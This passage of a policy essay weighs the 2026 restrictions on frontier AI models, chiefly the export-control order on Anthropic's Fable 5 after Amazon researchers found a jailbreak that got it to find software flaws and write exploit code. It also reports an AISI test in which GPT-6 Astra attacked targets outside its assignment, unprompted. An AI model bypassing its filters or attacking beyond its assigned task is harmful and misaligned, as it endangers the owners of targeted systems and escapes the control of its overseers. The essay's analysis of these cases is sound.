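Outside evaluators make it harder for a company or an agency to exaggerate or hide a danger. Two of them, METR and Redwood Research, examined the break-in at Hugging Face, and Leicht thinks many people would have trusted an intelligence agency's account much less. But evaluators need access, and RUSI points out that there is no agreement on how much is enough. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may also judge it too leniently, as credit-rating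 agencies did with the banks that paid them before 2008. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having a public body assign them to developers would reduce that problem.

### Legislation and executive discretion

Leicht calls his outlook "optimistic fatalism". He thinks governments will take control of powerful AI because the risks are real, so critics should try to divide that control instead of preventing it. Within the executive, he wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to stay involved, because once information is classified, only the intelligence agencies can claim to understand it. He also wants protection for whistleblowers at AI developers and their defence partners, and an investigator of AI incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about a plane crash but doesn't regulate airlines. If outside evaluators became better at testing than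 the NSA, they would weaken the argument that only the security services have the necessary skill.

Most of all, Leicht wants Congress to pass something soon, even if a later bill would be better. Legislators who act after a disaster tend to give the executive more power, and he cites the PATRIOT Act as an example. Winter and Bullock share some of his urgency, but they want the government to hold off on strict rules until the need is clear. Meanwhile, they want it to invest heavily in expertise, information and flexible legal powers now, because hiring experts and designing lawful authority takes years.

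Their strategy would prevent some of the clumsy measures that an unprepared government adopts in a panic. But it would also give officials the option of intervening, and Leicht worries that they will use it. Pettit would add that an uncontrolled option is a form of domination even before anyone uses it. The two proposals are compatible only if the statute that creates a power also specifies when officials may use it, who reviews them, and when it expires.

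Leicht's preferred bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would require model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The original version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on these subjects.

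On 19 November Trahan released an outline of changes to the bill that would make federal law a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain while a Republican president can veto it. If the present Congress ends without passing the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

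Even if it passes, the FRONTIER Act will deal with only part of the problem. Its audits and reports would give outsiders more information about what developers can do, which would help them detect hidden loyalties and correct exaggerated fears. But none of the duties listed in the lawmakers' summary would give the technician a right to appeal when a provider turns her away. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill with the revenue threshold, would instead give the government more control. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a system to slow down or shut down, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. That power might be invaluable during an attack, but given the Anthropic dispute, Congress would be wise to require a judge's approval within days.

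The White House has meanwhile arranged something weaker, a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An external auditor would be a real improvement if the companies let it see enough and publish its results. But the accord places no comparable limits on officials, and a company that displeases the president can't rely on it for protection.

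### Secrecy and speed

Officials object that these safeguards can defeat the purpose of a restriction. An impostor can use published criteria to work out which documents to forge. Disclosing the evidence for restricting a biology model might mean describing what the model can do with a virus. And if every order needs a hearing first, a developer could release the weights, or an attacker could complete an attack, before the hearing ends.

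The objection justifies keeping some details secret, but rarely the whole rule. A provider can publish that it admits hospital staff who confirm their employment, while keeping secret the signals it uses to detect forged letters. A government can publish that it restricts models that help trained teams plan biological attacks, how much the models helped, and who evaluated them, without releasing the plans. Keeping the threshold itself secret is harder to defend, because developers need to know the limit to stay below it.

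When evidence is too dangerous to publish, a judge can still see it in private. The record of America's secret surveillance court suggests how such review can go wrong. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 government applications, and for most of that time its judges heard only the government's side. The figure understates the court's scrutiny, because officials withdrew or changed some applications after judges raised doubts. In 2015 Congress provided for independent lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in important cases. A cleared lawyer could likewise challenge secret evidence on behalf of people like the technician, who could not read the evidence against selling her a model.

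Urgency is usually a reason to postpone full review rather than abandon it. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that officials believe is extremely dangerous, a judge could stop the release for a few days on thin evidence and require a full hearing before extending the order. If the officials were wrong, the developer would lose only about a week. American law already allows the government to act before a hearing when the danger is urgent. Lin objected that officials had not shown any urgency in Anthropic's case. They had negotiated with the company for months and had set the deadline themselves.

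## The tests applied to the restrictions of 2026

A company adopted some of the restrictions of 2026 voluntarily, while officials imposed another within a day. Six questions help compare them: how good the evidence of danger was, how much risk access would have added, whether the restriction worked, whether a milder measure was available, who bore the burden, and whether anyone could hold the decision-makers to account. The answers depend heavily on accounts from interested parties. Anthropic wrote much of the public record of the June order, and most of the officials who gave the other side spoke anonymously.

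### Project Glasswing

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms that run critical systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies. The partners were to repair their own software before criminals had a comparable tool. According to RUSI, OpenAI had already released a model in stages in 2019, GPT-2, which it feared people would use for propaganda.

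The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview was good by the standards of the field. AISI tested the model independently and found that it could take over a simulated company network, which no earlier model had done. This result also suggests that the marginal risk was high in April, since attackers had nothing equivalent.

The restriction worked, but imperfectly. Partners disclosed more flaws than before, although estimates of the increase range from 40 to 120 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), outsiders gained access to the model in April using information from a data breach. Access by a few intruders is still much less dangerous than selling the model to the public.

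In principle, Anthropic had the milder option of selling the model with its cyber abilities filtered out. It did this in June with Fable 5, after doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, but it may not have been able to do so safely in April. It could still have admitted more defenders sooner, since the burden fell on hospitals like the technician's and on nearly everyone outside the United States.

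The question of accountability became harder as the programme grew. Some weeks before the June order, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The firm named in press accounts denied any link to China.

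No statute required Anthropic to get this approval. In April the company mostly decided for itself whom to supply, but by June officials could effectively add or remove a customer. A firm that lost access this way had no published standard to meet and nobody to appeal to.

The April decision was justified as a delay, which becomes harder to defend over time because open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by three months to a year. By December, Mythos Preview was eight months old, so attackers might already have had a similar model.

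### The order of 12 June

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

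On 12 June officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Anthropic's sources say the company got 90 minutes and few details. Amodei refused, and at 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for foreign users, including the company's own foreign employees. By about ten that evening the company had switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the licence requirement as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

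The president's adviser David Sacks made the government's case in public. He said, according to Tom's Hardware, that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Amodei would not fix the barrier or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Digital Today reports that the government had the NSA review Amazon's findings before it acted. IAPP quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

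Officials may have had another motive. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when it discussed the bypass.

The government's position had some basis. Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release, so the public's safety depended on the filters. Amazon had found a way past them within days of the launch, which gave officials reason to suspect that others would too. Anthropic also expected that someone would eventually find a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. That Friday afternoon, officials could not know how wide a range Amazon's technique would unlock.

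### What the bypass unlocked

Anthropic answered the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

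Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the first statement did not mention. The company had by then compared Fable 5 with other models, and it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it.

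If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same thing with Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But Anthropic designed and ran the comparison while its most valuable product was off the market and it was preparing to go public. It also tested only what the Amazon researchers had found, not what a more determined attacker might have found with the same method.

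Anthropic has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Neither she nor the NSA was wholly independent, though. Anthropic had given her the report, and the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 went on sale, according to the *Washington Post*.

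An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. That reasoning explains why the government did not restrict GPT-5.5. It would also justify the order if the bypass had given users abilities that only Mythos had, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring bypasses on four criteria. The first is capability gain, or how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, which is the same as marginal risk. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first two. Outsiders should check the scale, because the companies that wrote it will have their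 own products scored on it. Even so, with a shared scale on 12 June, both sides could have argued about something more definite than whether the bypass was "serious".

### Protection and leverage

The order kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 days, but no public evidence shows that it stopped an attack. Criminals still had other models. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model that week to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. If officials mainly feared Chinese access to Mythos, switching off Mythos 5 may have shut out an intruder, but switching off Fable 5 did much less to block that access.

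The order was more effective as leverage. During the two weeks of talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks user requests that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on rules for future models. He kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic also says that federal testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's report of their view.

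Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It admits that the new classifier interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often, but gave no figure. When the technician asks Fable 5 why the hospital's scheduling program keeps crashing, the filter may now pass her request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 can find the flaws that the Amazon researchers found. So the fix that ended the dispute seems to have hindered attackers very little while making the product somewhat worse for honest users.

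Officials had milder options. They could have given Anthropic several days to repair the filter and asked it to watch for the technique in the meantime, since it was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. They could have limited the order to Mythos 5. On 26 June Lutnick himself narrowed the rule on Mythos 5 by exempting certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the exemption covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies.

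The government's best reply is that it had asked for a milder measure, a voluntary repair, and Anthropic had refused. That is a good answer for the first evening but a poor one for the following two weeks, when Anthropic's engineers were in Washington trying to settle the matter.

### The burden and the law

Anthropic says it had deployed the model to "hundreds of millions of people", nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. The order targeted only foreigners, and officials offered no evidence that nationality predicted misuse. It covered a Canadian programmer on a temporary visa in Ohio but not an American criminal. Even if Anthropic had been able to check passports, companies would have struggled to comply. Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every internal tool that might send requests to the two models, since a single foreign contractor's use could count as an export.

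The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies and another about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners from every country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The essay also questions whether a user who gets an answer from the model has received an export, because she never sees its weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had taken a similar view of remote software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, calling the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

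The procedure was poor. Lutnick sent a confidential letter without a hearing, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Miami Herald reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director. RUSI describes a letter whose signatories asked the same two officials to lift the controls and assess AI risks openly in future.

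Some critics suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this. The suspicion was reasonable, since a judge later found that the government had retaliated against the company in that dispute. But the June record is also consistent with sincere fear. Officials had approved a long list of Mythos users only weeks before the order, they acted on a warning from an Anthropic investor, and they lifted the order after 18 days.

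A shutdown of a few days while experts examined the bypass would have been defensible. On the public evidence, the 18-day worldwide shutdown was disproportionate, mainly because nobody showed that the bypass gave attackers anything new.

### OpenAI's limits on its own models

The episode influenced other developers. On 26 June, two weeks after officials had taken a rival's product off the market, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this arrangement but had not ordered it. OpenAI called it a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

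In September OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra differently. In *Path to Astra*, it called Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its safety framework. It sold the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and, as Axios reported that month, kept the full abilities for a small group of testers. It said it planned to widen access and loosen some safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

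OpenAI's own rating would be weak evidence by itself, but AISI also tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a September article in The Next Web. This result suggests a substantial added risk. It supports limiting what Astra may do unsupervised more than it supports vetting users, because an honest user could set off the same attack.

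OpenAI's approach burdens fewer people than Project Glasswing did, since everyone can use Astra for writing, research or ordinary programming. Security workers such as the technician lose the most, because they can have Astra explain a suspected flaw but perhaps not prove that it is real. In April she could hope that another company would sell her what Anthropic would not. By September both leading developers reserved their strongest cyber tools for people they had vetted, so each company's refusal had become more like a restriction on her liberty.

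OpenAI's limits are justified for now if small defenders can realistically join the vetted group. If OpenAI admits only large companies, the limits have the same defect as Project Glasswing, and OpenAI should set a date for the wider access it has promised.

### A voluntary review on secret terms

As written, the 30-day review in the executive order of 2 June is the mildest of the restrictions, because developers may decline it. A month's delay does the technician little harm, and the review covers only the models likely to add the most to existing risk.

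The details are harder to assess because the testing framework is secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials then showed it to selected technology companies. They mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy helped the largest developers and kept everyone else uninformed.

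Secrecy can protect the test methods, but that doesn't explain why a small company may not know whether the review applies to it. RUSI also asks whether 30 days is the minimum needed for a cyber review or just the period the two sides could agree on, and whether officials may use the model for anything besides testing. Outsiders can't check whether a measure is the mildest effective one if they don't know what it involves.

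The government has published little evidence of whether the reviews work. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of AI systems. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish, adds that a White House office recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will change or bury inconvenient findings, though others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI has no permanent director and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is the body best placed to settle a dispute like the one over Amazon's bypass, but its findings would be much more convincing if it were independent and published them.

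Taking part was still voluntary in November, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. According to the same report, the president's AI task force turned to incentives, asking agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for a year so that developers would report them. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report incidents.

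### The exemption for open models

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that, according to three people familiar with the August framework, it does not apply to open-weight models. The framework focuses on the leading closed products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The exemption covers American open models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection's Beam.

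Instead of exempting open models, a better rule would apply one capability threshold to every model and give small developers free help with the tests. There is a good liberal argument for the exemption, since open models are less capable than the best closed ones, small companies and hospitals can run them cheaply, and a review might push some of their developers out of the market. But if the framework already has a capability threshold, weak open models fall below it and need no exemption. The exemption makes a difference only when an open model is powerful enough to cross the threshold, and a review before release would matter most then, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

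The administration has looked for other ways to limit Chinese open models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a November Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes a plan to make American companies disclose on their websites any use of these models. Airbnb, for instance, would have to say that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials hoped to discourage such use without banning it. Three people told Reuters about the proposal, but it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

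The proposal would leave everyone free to use the models, so it hardly restricts access. It resembles the warning labels that Mill accepted for poisons. But a label is useful only if people can learn from it what the danger is, and they would learn little from "made in China" about whether a model leaks customers' data or contains hidden flaws. Disclosure also couldn't prevent misuse by a criminal who downloads Kimi, because he would have no website on which to disclose it. The proposal makes more sense as industrial policy to keep American firms from depending on Chinese suppliers. If that is its purpose, officials should defend it on those grounds and explain why a US government website was using an Alibaba model in September.

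A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may do much more. It requires licences meant to keep Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power in other countries. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Moonshot said the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses this access entirely. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, was already late with its next flagship model, a delay that one source blamed partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

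These forecasts come from unnamed people, but they support the view that withholding a model can lengthen its lead as well as delay attackers. The delay would give defenders more time to repair their software, but it would also make people like the technician wait longer for a cheap model that nobody can switch off.

### Verdicts, and where judges would differ

| | Project Glasswing (April) | Order of 12 June | Limits on Astra (September) | June order and August framework | Disclosure proposal (November) |
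|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Good, partly independent | Thin, and disputed | Fairly good, partly independent | Good for the strongest models | Little about misuse |
| Marginal risk | High in April, falling since | Apparently very low | Probably high | Probably high for covered models | Not shown |
| Did it work? | Partly | As leverage, but not visibly as protection | Too early to say | No public results | Not adopted |
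| Milder means | Wider vetting | Several | Wider vetting | Published criteria | A label for all models |
| Main burden | Small and foreign defenders | All users, foreigners by design | Security workers outside the vetted group | Small developers | Firms that use Chinese models |
| Accountability | Weak, with an unclear state role | Very weak | Weak | Weak while the terms are secret | Depends on a formal rule |
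| Verdict | Justified as a temporary delay | Disproportionate after the first few days | Justified for now, if small defenders can qualify | Review justified, secrecy not | Light burden, but a poor fit to any security aim |

Fair-minded people would disagree most about the June order. Under Alexy's formula, a moderate interference that rests on plausible evidence of a serious harm ends in a tie. If Anthropic's tests were right, the harm that the order prevented was light, and the order clearly fails, with a result of 2 / (1 × 1/2) = 4. The case therefore depends largely on how strongly a narrow bypass indicates that worse ones exist. A judge who defers to officials in emergencies, as Posner and Vermeule recommend, would uphold the order for longer than a judge who insists on facts about the particular danger. Both should change their minds if the government published the NSA's review and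 it showed that Amazon's technique allowed attacks that were not possible with other models.

People applying these tests would disagree about Project Glasswing for a different reason. Someone who thinks a company may sell to whomever it likes would think its restrictions needed no justification, at least until officials began to approve the lists. A follower of Pettit would object even to a generous programme if the provider could drop customers at will.

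Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that anyone can keep AI capabilities from spreading, could regard the exemption for open models as the most sensible part of the framework. Barnett, who worries about releases that nobody can reverse, would see it as the largest gap. Their disagreement will become much more pressing if an open-weight model ever shows the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.
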